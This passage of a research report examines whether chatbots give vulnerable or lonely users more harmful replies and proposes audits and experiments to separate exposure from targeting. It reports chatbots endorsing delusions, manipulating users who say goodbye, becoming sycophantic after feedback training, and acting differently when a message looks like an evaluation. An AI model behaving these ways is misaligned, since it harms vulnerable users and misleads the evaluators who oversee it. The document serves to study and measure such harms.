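A chatbot that agrees too readily with everyone can give vulnerable users more harmful replies just because of what they write. In the logs, replies closely follow the user's lead. Chatbots in Moore and colleagues' logs were 7.4 times as likely to express romantic interest within three messages after the user had done so. Sharma and colleagues likewise found that in conversations where Claude might distort a user's view of reality, the user most often sought confirmation and then built on it.

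Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, tried to separate the two sides' contributions in the logs of 19 people. Users endorsed a delusion in 15.3% of their messages and chatbots in 28.6% of theirs. The researchers' model predicts whether the next message will endorse a delusion from the earlier messages that did, with each one's influence fading over time:

| Direction of influence | Strength | Turns until half the influence is gone | Average influence |
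|---|---|---|---|
| User to chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Chatbot to user | 1.25 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| User to the user's own later messages | 1.01 | 2.40 | 0.39 |
| Chatbot to its own later replies | 1.25 | 2.52 | 1.09 |

The average influence is in log-odds, so 1.09 means that the odds of a delusional reply about tripled. Users' delusional messages strongly affected the next reply, but the effect faded almost immediately. The chatbots' own earlier replies mattered more over a whole conversation, and a chatbot that had endorsed a delusion tended to keep doing so.

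The order of events doesn't prove that one side caused what the other wrote. A user who hasn't slept for three days may become more delusional with every message, whatever the chatbot replies. The labels could also exaggerate the connection, because the labelling model received the three messages before each one it labelled. A wild claim from the user might have made the model more likely to label an ambiguous reply as an endorsement.

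If harmful replies come in runs, a comparison between groups needs more data. The first worked example compared 150 harmful replies with 300 and assumed replies were independent. If harmful replies always came in runs of ten, there would be only 15 and 30 separate episodes, and chance alone would produce a gap that large about 4% of the time.

### Replies to goodbyes

Companion apps sometimes respond to a goodbye by trying to keep the user talking. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested six popular apps and found manipulative replies to 37% of 1,200 farewells. Some replies made the user feel guilty for leaving, and others hinted at something the user would miss. In experiments with 3,300 American adults, such replies increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times. People stayed out of curiosity or anger rather than enjoyment.

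GPT-4o wrote the users' side of the conversations, although the abstract calls the goodbyes "real farewells". Each simulated user exchanged four pairs of messages with the app and then sent a randomly chosen goodbye. The researchers knew exactly how many goodbyes they had sent, so they had a clear denominator.

The study can't show whether the apps used these tactics equally on everyone, because the researchers didn't make some simulated users seem lonelier than others. The apps could have manipulated 37% of goodbyes at random, or chosen when to do it based on what the user had said. Four exchanges may also be too few for an app to learn much about someone.

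In a preliminary study, the researchers analysed logs of real conversations to see how often people say goodbye to chatbots. On Flourish, a wellness app, 11.5% of 20,810 conversations contained a farewell, and on the older chatbot Cleverbot, 23.2% of 2,650 did. Farewells were more common in conversations with more messages, and appeared in over half of the longest ones. This is partly because the researchers searched the whole conversation for words such as "bye", which have more chances to occur in a long conversation.

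Even a tactic used equally on everyone would therefore reach some people more often. Suppose an app responds manipulatively to 37% of goodbyes, whoever sends them. Sociable users have conversations of 10 replies and say goodbye in 10% of them, while lonely users have conversations of 50 replies and say goodbye in 50%. In 100 conversations, the sociable users receive 3.7 manipulative replies on average and the lonely users 18.5. But the rates are the same for both groups, at 3.7 per 1,000 replies and 37% of goodbyes. A researcher who counted only manipulative conversations would find a fivefold gap even though the app did not target lonely users.

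### Long conversations

Longer conversations can also raise the rate of harmful replies, because safeguards may weaken in long exchanges, as OpenAI has acknowledged. The runs of delusional replies in Mehta and colleagues' data suggest one reason, since a longer conversation contains more of the chatbot's own mistakes for its later replies to match.

Suppose vulnerable users receive 40% of their replies among the first 20 of a conversation and 60% later on, while for other users the split is 80% and 20%. Two invented chatbots could then produce the same overall rates for different reasons:

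| Harmful replies per 1,000 | First 20 replies | Later replies | All replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot A, vulnerable users | 1.0 | 3.0 | 2.2 |
| Chatbot A, other users | 1.0 | 3.0 | 1.4 |
| Chatbot B, vulnerable users | 2.2 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| Chatbot B, other users | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

Chatbot A's replies become more harmful as conversations go on, but equally so for vulnerable users and other users. Chatbot B's replies don't become more harmful over time, but vulnerable users get more harmful replies from the start. Only comparing the two groups of users at the same point in their conversations shows this difference between the chatbots.

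Harmful replies may also lengthen conversations. Moore and colleagues found that conversations continued for more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest, and more than 50% longer after one in which the chatbot misrepresented itself as sentient. They adjusted for the proportion of the conversation that came before each message. But a message halfway through a 100-message conversation has 50 messages after it, while one halfway through a 20-message conversation has only 10. The analysis therefore shows mainly that these messages occur in longer conversations. Romance may keep people talking, or it may take a long conversation to develop.

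Comparing replies at the same point in each conversation is still right for testing whether a chatbot responds to vulnerability, though it leaves out any harm the chatbot does by prolonging conversations. Matching the earlier messages as well could hide targeting. If a chatbot flatters a lonely user in its second reply and keeps to that flattery for fifty more, the later replies might look just like those to a contented user with the same history, because the difference arose in the second reply. One remedy is to compare how soon each group receives its first harmful reply.

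Comparing users at the same point in a conversation may not be enough if the chatbot remembers earlier conversations. THE Journal's *OpenAI to Enhance ChatGPT Safety Features* (2025) notes that ChatGPT's ability to refer to past conversations makes consistent safeguards harder to maintain. The chatbot's tenth reply to a heavy user could draw on months of stored details that it wouldn't have for a new user.

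Companies also change how their chatbots handle long conversations. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes updates for detecting subtle or evolving cues that a user may be at risk. If the updates work, signs of vulnerability should now lead to safer replies, and logs from before and after May 2026 could show opposite differences between vulnerable users and others. A researcher who pooled the logs might find no difference.

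### When the classifier is wrong

Nobody can read millions of replies, so researchers use language models to classify them. Harmful replies are rare in ordinary use, so false alarms are as much of a problem here as in OpenAI's estimates of users in crisis. The table shows what researchers would measure if a classifier caught 80% of harmful replies but wrongly flagged 1% of harmless ones. In the last row, the classifier wrongly flags 2% of harmless replies to vulnerable users, perhaps because a sad conversation makes an ordinary reply look worse.

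| Classifier | True rates per 1,000 (vulnerable, others) | Measured rates per 1,000 | Measured ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 2 and 1 | 2.0 and 1.0 | 2.0 |
| 1% false alarms for both groups | 2 and 1 | 11.6 and 10.8 | 1.07 |
| 2% false alarms for vulnerable users, 1% for others | 1 and 1 | 20.8 and 10.8 | 1.9 |

Errors in judging replies can hide almost all of a real doubling between user groups, even when the error rate is the same for both groups. When the rates differ, the errors can also create a near doubling where there was no difference. Judging replies without knowing the user's group is meant to prevent this false difference, but it doesn't reveal a real one that equal error rates have hidden.

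Real classifiers can be less accurate than this. Mehta and colleagues' classifier caught 82% of the chatbot messages that most human raters considered delusional, and about 75% of the messages it flagged were delusional by the same standard. At face value, these figures imply that it wrongly flagged roughly one in ten non-delusional messages. That is tolerable in logs where more than a quarter of replies endorse a delusion, but in ordinary traffic the false alarms could far outnumber the real cases. The human raters also agreed with one another only moderately, so their judgments are an imperfect standard for checking the classifier.

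Sharma and colleagues compared Opus with a human rater on 50 conversations, with seven ratings per conversation. The two matched exactly 74% of the time and were within one level 96% of the time. But a one-level difference can separate "mild", which doesn't count toward the main results, from "moderate", which does. Sharma and colleagues don't report whether errors were more common for vulnerable users.

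Mistakenly putting some vulnerable people in the comparison group makes the two groups more alike. Classifying people from their early messages makes this mistake more common, since many won't mention their loneliness until later.

Reading flagged messages by hand can catch the classifier's false alarms. Two members of Moore's team checked every user message that the classifier had labelled as suicidal or violent, and confirmed 69 of the 81 suicidal labels but only 82 of the 133 violent ones. At the 1% false-alarm rate in the table, a reviewer would need to read about 13 flagged replies to other users to find one that was harmful. A company could do this, but its employees would be reading intimate conversations.

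### Privacy and access to company data

Sharma and colleagues avoided this by having no one read the conversations. Automated systems rated and summarized them, and privacy restrictions limited the analysis to single conversations. This protects users but prevents some of the most useful comparisons. For example, someone might tell Claude on Monday that they have nobody to talk to, then ask about a medicine on Tuesday. The second request doesn't reveal any vulnerability, so it would be fair to compare Claude's reply with its replies to other people who asked the same question. But this analysis might count the person as vulnerable on Monday and not on Tuesday. The researchers also couldn't calculate how many replies each vulnerable person received.

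As outside researchers, Moore and colleagues had to find participants through a survey, a support group and journalists, so they saw only people who believed they had been harmed and were willing to share their logs. They recommend that companies give independent researchers anonymized data about people who were harmed and about borderline cases in which nobody reported harm. The borderline cases would help, but comparing groups also requires ordinary conversations.

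Companies decide which analyses of their own logs to publish, and a company that found its chatbot gave lonely users worse replies would have an obvious reason not to publish that finding. The lack of published harmful-reply rates by group is therefore not evidence that the rates are equal. Sharma and colleagues published their rating instructions, so other companies could repeat the analysis. With a few changes, such as rating vulnerability from early messages and rating each reply for harm, Anthropic or any other company with similar records could calculate the rate for each group without sharing transcripts.

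## A study that could separate exposure from targeting

Users choose what to ask and how long to keep talking, so even a perfect count from company records can't by itself show whether chatbots target vulnerable people. Experiments can control both choices. Separating exposure from targeting would take an audit that varies what the user reveals, a comparison of models trained with and without user feedback, and a trial that limits how much people use a chatbot.

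### The YouTube precedent

Researchers faced a similar problem with YouTube. Critics claimed that its recommendations pushed people toward political extremes, but people who watched extreme videos might have been looking for them anyway. *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2024) separated these two explanations by using automated accounts that copied real people.

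The researchers had browsing records from a panel of 87,988 Americans. For each of 125 viewing histories, four bots logged in to YouTube and watched the same 60 videos in the same order, so YouTube had the same information about all four. One bot then watched the next 60 videos the real person had chosen. The other three watched only what YouTube recommended. One took the top video in the sidebar, one a random video from the sidebar and one a random video from the homepage.

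*effect of the person's preferences = partisanship of what the person chose − partisanship of what YouTube recommended*

This difference was positive under all three rules, so on average the recommendations were more moderate than people's own choices. It was larger for people who had watched more far-right videos. In another experiment, bots copied a far-right viewer's history and then switched to a moderate viewer's. Far-right videos almost disappeared from the sidebar within about 30 videos of the switch but kept appearing on the homepage, especially after a long far-right history.

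Annenberg School for Communication's *The YouTube Algorithm Isn't Radicalizing People* reports that the researchers hope others will use their method to study AI-mediated platforms. Much of the method would work for chatbots. Giving bots identical histories removes self-selection, because the bots then differ only in what the researchers make them do next. Hosseinmardi and colleagues also classified viewers by their first 60 videos only, and a chatbot study should measure vulnerability beforehand for the same reason. Only 1.12% of the histories showed heavy far-right viewing, so they oversampled these histories and later weighted the results to match the true proportions. A chatbot study could do the same with vulnerable users.

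Conversations are harder to copy than viewing histories. A bot can watch the next video on a list regardless of what YouTube recommends, but a person's next message to a chatbot depends on the last reply. If researchers send a real user's messages to a new model, it will reply differently, and the user's next message may no longer make sense. Researchers can instead give the model a fixed transcript and judge only its next reply, as *DelusionEval* did, but the model may imitate the earlier replies in the transcript.

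A bot also can't simply follow a chatbot's recommendations, because somebody has to write the user's messages. The closest equivalent would be a simulated user who raises nothing new and accepts whatever the chatbot suggests. If these conversations became more harmful than the real person's, that would suggest the chatbot was steering conversations toward harm.

The YouTube experiment also doesn't test for targeting. It compares people's choices with recommendations, but doesn't show whether YouTube would treat a lonely person differently from a contented one with an otherwise identical history. Testing that requires two copies of each history, one with signs of loneliness and one without.

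### A factorial audit

A *factorial* experiment varies several things at once and tests every combination. Varying three things in two ways each gives eight versions of every request:

| What varies | One version | The other version |
|---|---|---|
| Cue to vulnerability | "I don't have anyone to talk to about this" | "I've talked to a few friends about this" |
| History | A few earlier messages | Fifty earlier exchanges |
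| Stated use | "I hardly ever use this" | "I talk to you for hours every day" |

The request itself stays the same, word for word. It should be something that people ask whether or not they are vulnerable, such as whether to lend money to a brother or take a second sleeping pill. The audit estimates

*targeting effect = harmful-reply rate with the cue − harmful-reply rate with the neutral statement*

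averaged over the combinations of history and stated use. In the terms used earlier, this is a controlled direct effect.

The study needs to vary stated use separately from loneliness. A model might give worse replies to anyone who says they talk to it for hours, whether or not they are lonely. If heavy use and loneliness always appeared together, researchers couldn't tell which one the model was responding to.

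The audit varies history because a long conversation can change a model's behaviour regardless of what was said. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) had 38 students use a chatbot for two weeks, then tested how five models gave personal advice with and without the students' histories. Adding a profile drawn from the history increased excessive agreement by 45% in Gemini 2.5 Pro and 33% in Claude Sonnet 4, but made no significant difference in GPT 5.1. In Llama 4 Scout, agreement rose by 15% even with a synthetic history. Researchers should therefore compare a lonely person's long history with an equally long neutral one.

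Some cues should also come from the chatbot's memory of the user's earlier conversations, because *Recalling Too Well* (2026) finds that retrieving such details may increase sycophancy.

The audit needs many different requests, because a model's replies to a few of them reveal little about how it would handle others. *Adaptive Capitulation* (2026) collected 900 sessions with production models, but these came from only three scripted conversations, with randomness in the replies set as low as possible, so it shows precisely how each model handles just those three. *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (2025) got more variety by turning 18 documented cases of harm into 2,160 scenarios, varying details such as the user's age, gender and social status. These scenarios all involve serious mental health problems, so the audit would need to combine them with more ordinary requests.

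#### Scoring each reply twice

Scorers should judge the replies without knowing which version of the request produced them. Researchers can check whether this worked by asking scorers to guess the version. If they guess better than chance, their sympathy for lonely users may have affected the scores.

Blind scoring can miss harm that depends on who receives the reply. For example, a fasting plan may be fine for most people but dangerous for someone with an eating disorder. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) scored real conversations with and without information about the user's health. About a quarter of the conversations rated low-risk without this information were rated high-risk with it. In *Safe for Whom?* (2025), advice to highly vulnerable users scored about a point lower on a seven-point safety scale when scorers took the user's circumstances into account. This held even when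 users had mentioned some of those circumstances in their requests.

The best solution is to score each reply twice, once with the cue hidden from the rater (blind) and once with it shown (informed). Lower blind scores when the prompt includes the cue would show that the model wrote worse replies to those prompts. If only the informed scores differ, the model may have written equally good replies to everyone but failed to adapt them to people who needed something else, which can do serious harm but isn't targeting.

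#### When the model detects a test

Models may behave differently when a message looks like a test. In *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026), a note that the conversation was a scored safety evaluation changed models' behaviour about 3.5 times as much on harmful prompts as on benign ones. An obviously scripted confession of loneliness could have a similar effect, and if it makes the model more careful, the audit could miss targeting that occurs in real conversations. Using cues from real histories, with the users' consent, would reduce this risk.

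Testing only through a developer's programming interface can also miss behavior that occurs only in the app. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) quotes a post, apparently by someone at OpenAI, saying that ChatGPT may switch models mid-conversation when sensitive or emotional topics come up. If so, the cue might change which model answers. Researchers should therefore repeat part of the audit in the app.

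### Comparing models before and after training on feedback

An audit of a finished model can detect targeting but not explain how it arose. To test for optimised targeting, researchers can run the same audit on a model before and after training on user feedback:

*effect of feedback training = targeting effect after training − targeting effect before training*

Williams and colleagues tested a similar change with simulated users. Testing it in a real product is harder because companies usually change several things at once. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that an April 2025 update to GPT-4o added a reward based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down, but also changed how the model used memory and newer data. OpenAI thinks each change may have contributed to the model's excessive agreement. Comparing the models before and after the update would measure the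 combined effect of these changes.

The company could solve this by training two versions from the same starting point and using the feedback reward for only one. It should repeat the training several times, because runs can differ by chance.

For a stricter test, the company could train a third version on the same feedback but swap users' histories at random among the rated conversations. The model would still learn what people tend to like, but it couldn't learn from the histories who likes harmful replies. If the ordinary version targeted lonely users and this one didn't, the ordinary version probably learned from the histories which users it could please with harmful replies. To test whether heavy users have too much influence, the company could also train a version in which each person's ratings carry the same total weight.

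OpenAI's usual tests were not designed to detect any of this. The company tried the April update on a small number of users and looked at aggregate measures such as ratings and usage. The results seemed positive, and OpenAI launched the update. These averages could look good even if the model had become much worse for 2% of users.

*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (Keeman and Keeman, 2026) shows how to compare models with identical scripts. The study put GPT-4o and two newer OpenAI models through 14 emotional conversations, five times each. From GPT-4o to GPT-5-mini, the average score for detecting a crisis rose from 8.41 to 9.20 out of 10, but the score for safe advice fell from 9.70 to 9.28. The overall score hardly changed. An audit for targeting should score missed crises and bad advice separately, because a single measure could hide opposite changes. Keeman and Keeman didn't test for targeting,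 since they had no matching scripts for users who weren't vulnerable. The three models also differed in much more than feedback training.

### A field experiment with a usage limit

The audit and the comparison of models examine replies, but not what they do to people. For that, researchers would recruit existing users and measure their loneliness, distress and dependence. They would divide them into more and less vulnerable groups and randomly assign people within each group to a usage limit or to their normal use. The experiment estimates, for each group,

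*benefit of the limit = average harm with normal use − average harm with the limit*

The limit should be in messages rather than minutes, because it is meant to reduce the number of replies. It should also be proportional to each person's usual use. In the first worked example, a fixed limit of 20 messages a day would cut vulnerable users' messages from 50 to 20 and leave the others at 10. Only vulnerable users could then benefit, even if each reply affected everyone equally. Asking everyone to halve their usual number of messages would cut vulnerable users' messages from 50 to 25 and the others' from 10 to 5. Researchers could then compare the benefit per message given up.

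A limit also affects people in ways unrelated to harmful replies, as the abstention trial suggests. It removes good replies, frees up time and may annoy people. Researchers should therefore collect the conversations, with consent, and count the harmful replies each group received.

The same experiment could turn off a feature, such as messages urging users to return, for a random half of each group. This would estimate the feature's total effect, so the researchers shouldn't adjust for use.

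Measuring susceptibility directly would take a separate experiment. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reports nine studies with 10,101 people, which measured how often a model used manipulative tactics separately from how much it changed people's beliefs or behaviour. Researchers could use a similar design with low-stakes topics to see whether the same message influences lonely people more than others. Such an experiment wouldn't show how susceptible lonely people are to encouragement of self-harm.

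### What each explanation predicts

The table shows the results expected if each explanation were the only one. "Self-selection alone" means distressed people use the chatbot more but it does no harm. The next two rows assume the chatbot gives harmful replies to distressed and other users at the same rate, and "uniform harmful behaviour" also assumes both groups are equally susceptible to harm.

| Explanation | Audit: difference in harmful-reply rate when the user seems vulnerable | Comparison of models: change in that difference after feedback training | Field experiment: benefit of the limit per message given up |
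|---|---|---|---|
| Self-selection alone | None | None | None in either group |
| Differential susceptibility | None | None | Larger for vulnerable users |
| Uniform harmful behaviour | None | None, though everyone's rate may rise | Equal in both groups |
| Targeting without optimisation | Higher | None | Larger for vulnerable users |
| Optimised targeting | Higher | Increases | Larger for vulnerable users |

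On its own, the field experiment can't distinguish susceptibility from targeting, because either would produce a larger benefit for vulnerable users. The audit can distinguish them, but it can't show whether anyone was harmed, so neither can replace the other.

Real results will probably reflect a mixture of causes. Suppose the benefit per message is ten times as large for vulnerable users, and the audit finds that cues double the harmful-reply rate. Targeting would account for a factor of two. The remaining factor of five could come from susceptibility, differences in what the groups ask about, or other effects of using a chatbot less.

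A null result in the audit would also apply only to the models, requests and cues tested. The red and blue profiles in Williams and colleagues' experiment showed that a model can respond to details that nobody would think to include.

### How many replies the study needs

Suppose the harmful-reply rate is 1 in 1,000 without a cue and 2 in 1,000 with one. The number of independent replies needed in each group is approximately

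*n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²*

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rates, 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level, and 0.84 comes from 80% power. The result is about 7.85 × 0.002995 ÷ 0.000001, or 23,500 replies per group.

Replies in the same conversation aren't independent, so researchers who score all of them need more. They can allow for this by multiplying by the *design effect*:

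*design effect = 1 + (replies per conversation − 1) × correlation between replies in the same conversation*

With 50 replies per conversation and a correlation of 0.05 between replies in the same conversation, the design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.05 = 3.45. The study then needs about 81,000 replies per group, from around 1,620 conversations.

Other assumptions change the number a great deal:

| Harmful replies per 1,000 in the two groups | Scoring | Independent replies needed per group |
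|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Perfect | 23,500 |
| 1 and 1.5 | Perfect | 78,000 |
| 10 and 20 | Perfect | 2,300 |
| 1 and 2 | Classifier that catches 80% of harmful replies and wrongly flags 1% of the rest | 278,000 |
| 1 and 2 | The same classifier, with people checking every flagged reply | 29,400 |

Checking the flagged replies by hand cuts the required sample by about 90%, if the checkers make no mistakes. An audit could send 500 requests in eight versions, 15 times each, producing 60,000 replies, half of them with the cue. If the researchers score only the reply to the final request, the checkers would have to read about 670 flagged replies. Replies to the same request will resemble one another, but much of this resemblance cancels out because each request appears equally often with and without the cue. If the cue's effect varies a lot between requests, the researchers would need more than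 500 requests.

Using riskier requests also reduces the sample the study needs. If 10 in 1,000 replies are harmful in one group and 20 in 1,000 are harmful in the other, 2,300 replies per group are enough. But those rates wouldn't represent ordinary use, so the study should include ordinary requests as well.

Testing whether the cue matters more after a long history takes about four times as many replies as detecting a cue effect of the same size. To detect that feedback training had created a difference of 1 in 1,000 where there was none before, researchers would need about 39,000 independent replies in each of four groups (with and without the cue, before and after training).

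The field experiment would also have to be large. Detecting a benefit of 0.10 standard deviations takes about 3,100 people. Detecting whether the benefit differs by that much between vulnerable users and others takes about 12,600, or 6,300 if people's initial answers explain half the variation in their later ones. Half of these people would have to be vulnerable. Zhao and colleagues screened 7,900 people to find 625 participants for their abstention trial, so recruitment may be the hardest part.

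### Natural experiments from product changes

Companies sometimes change a chatbot for all users at once, which lets researchers compare people before and after without running a trial. Such a comparison assumes that:

- nothing else that affects the outcome changed at the same time
- users' earlier trends would have continued
- people didn't react before the change took effect
- the data cover similar people before and after.

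Replika's removal of erotic role-play in February 2023 shows how hard it is to meet these conditions. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* compared Reddit posts before and after the update. The daily share of negative posts rose by 11 percentage points, whereas it fell by one point around the same date in 2022, so a seasonal trend is an unlikely explanation. But the number of posts also rose from 93 to 374 a day, which means that many of the people posting afterwards had probably not been posting before. Replika also tightened its age checks around the same time, after Italy's data protection authority ordered it to stop processing Italians' data. The researchers acknowledge that the comparison can't establish causation.

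When a company withdraws a chatbot, the loss itself can cause distress. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) describes posts from users who felt that OpenAI had taken away a trusted colleague when it removed GPT-4o. So if lonely users felt worse afterwards, this wouldn't show that GPT-4o had been good for them, or that its replacement gave them worse replies. OpenAI also announced in January 2026 that it would retire GPT-4o in February, so some people may have become upset, or started using another chatbot, while they still had access.

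Age limits allow a closer comparison. Keeman and Keeman report that Character.AI banned users under 18 in October 2025. Researchers could compare how 17-year-olds and 18-year-olds changed after the ban, since the two groups are similar in most other ways. The comparison would be misleading if many 17-year-olds lied about their age. If those who lost access moved to another app, it would measure the effect of losing Character.AI, but not of giving up companion chatbots. It also would not show whether Character.AI had treated vulnerable teenagers differently from others.

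The April 2025 update to GPT-4o may be the most useful natural experiment for studying targeting. OpenAI released it on 24 and 25 April without prominent advance notice and began to withdraw it on 28 April. If the update caused targeting, the difference in harmful-reply rates between vulnerable users and others should have grown after the release and shrunk after the withdrawal. Few other events in users' lives would follow that pattern. People who had heard about the problem may have sent unusual messages to test the model, so researchers would still need to compare similar requests. OpenAI could make this comparison if it kept the conversations, but it couldn't separate the effect of the new feedback reward from that of the rest of the update.

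### Consent, safeguards and access to data

The audit puts nobody at risk if researchers write the messages themselves. Using real histories requires consent and a way for people to remove parts they don't want to share. Jain and colleagues let participants delete any exchange from the study, and only six did, removing 14 queries in total. Messages can also reveal things about friends and relatives who haven't agreed to take part, so researchers should remove those details.

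People who share their chat histories may differ from those who don't. In the Character.AI study, the researchers used a statistical model to try to correct for this. They paraphrased the donated chats they described, while Cheng and colleagues withheld participants' conversations for privacy reasons but published their other materials. Other researchers could check such work in a secure system that lets them analyze transcripts without copying them.

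Researchers can already answer part of the question with donated histories. *Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories* (2026) linked people's histories to their scores on a depression questionnaire. Mental health made up 5.7% of conversations for people with higher scores and 3.1% for the others, but ChatGPT was generally not more sycophantic toward people with higher scores. This is some evidence from real use against targeting through flattery. The finding doesn't cover other kinds of harmful reply, and depressed people who were willing to share their histories may not be typical.

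The field experiment carries more risk. It should only reduce use or remove features, never assign anyone to heavier use or worse replies. A usage limit mustn't end a conversation in which someone is talking about suicide. With this exception, some of the most vulnerable participants will exceed their limit, but researchers can still compare everyone by assigned group.

Participants should be able to leave the study or restore their usual settings at any time. A follow-up experiment in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* suggests being able to restore settings would help. In it, people who use AI companions imagined that an update had made their companion cold. Their average mourning score was 51 out of 100 if they couldn't undo the update and 39 if they could. An independent board should also monitor participants' distress and have the power to stop the trial.

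Excluding everyone at risk would be safer, but the study would miss the people it is about. *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (2026), a four-day withdrawal study with 11 knowledge workers, selected people who depended on chatbots for practical tasks but did not examine emotional dependence. A larger trial could start with a small reduction in chatbot use for people at moderate risk and include people at higher risk only if the first group came to no harm. Payment also needs care, because a large sum could push someone short of money to give up a chatbot they rely on.

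Companies already experiment on users when they test updates. If they measured harmful replies separately for vulnerable users in those tests, they would find problems before a full launch, but they would also have to infer who is vulnerable. They should use that information only for safety, since it could also help them target people.

Outside researchers can do the audit with ordinary access to a chatbot, and they can limit use with a browser extension like the one Zhao and colleagues used for abstention. They can also compare feedback training in open models. For a commercial model, they need the company to provide versions from before and after training, a record of what else changed, and details of how it weighted users' ratings. The company should also agree, before the study starts, to let the researchers publish whatever they find.
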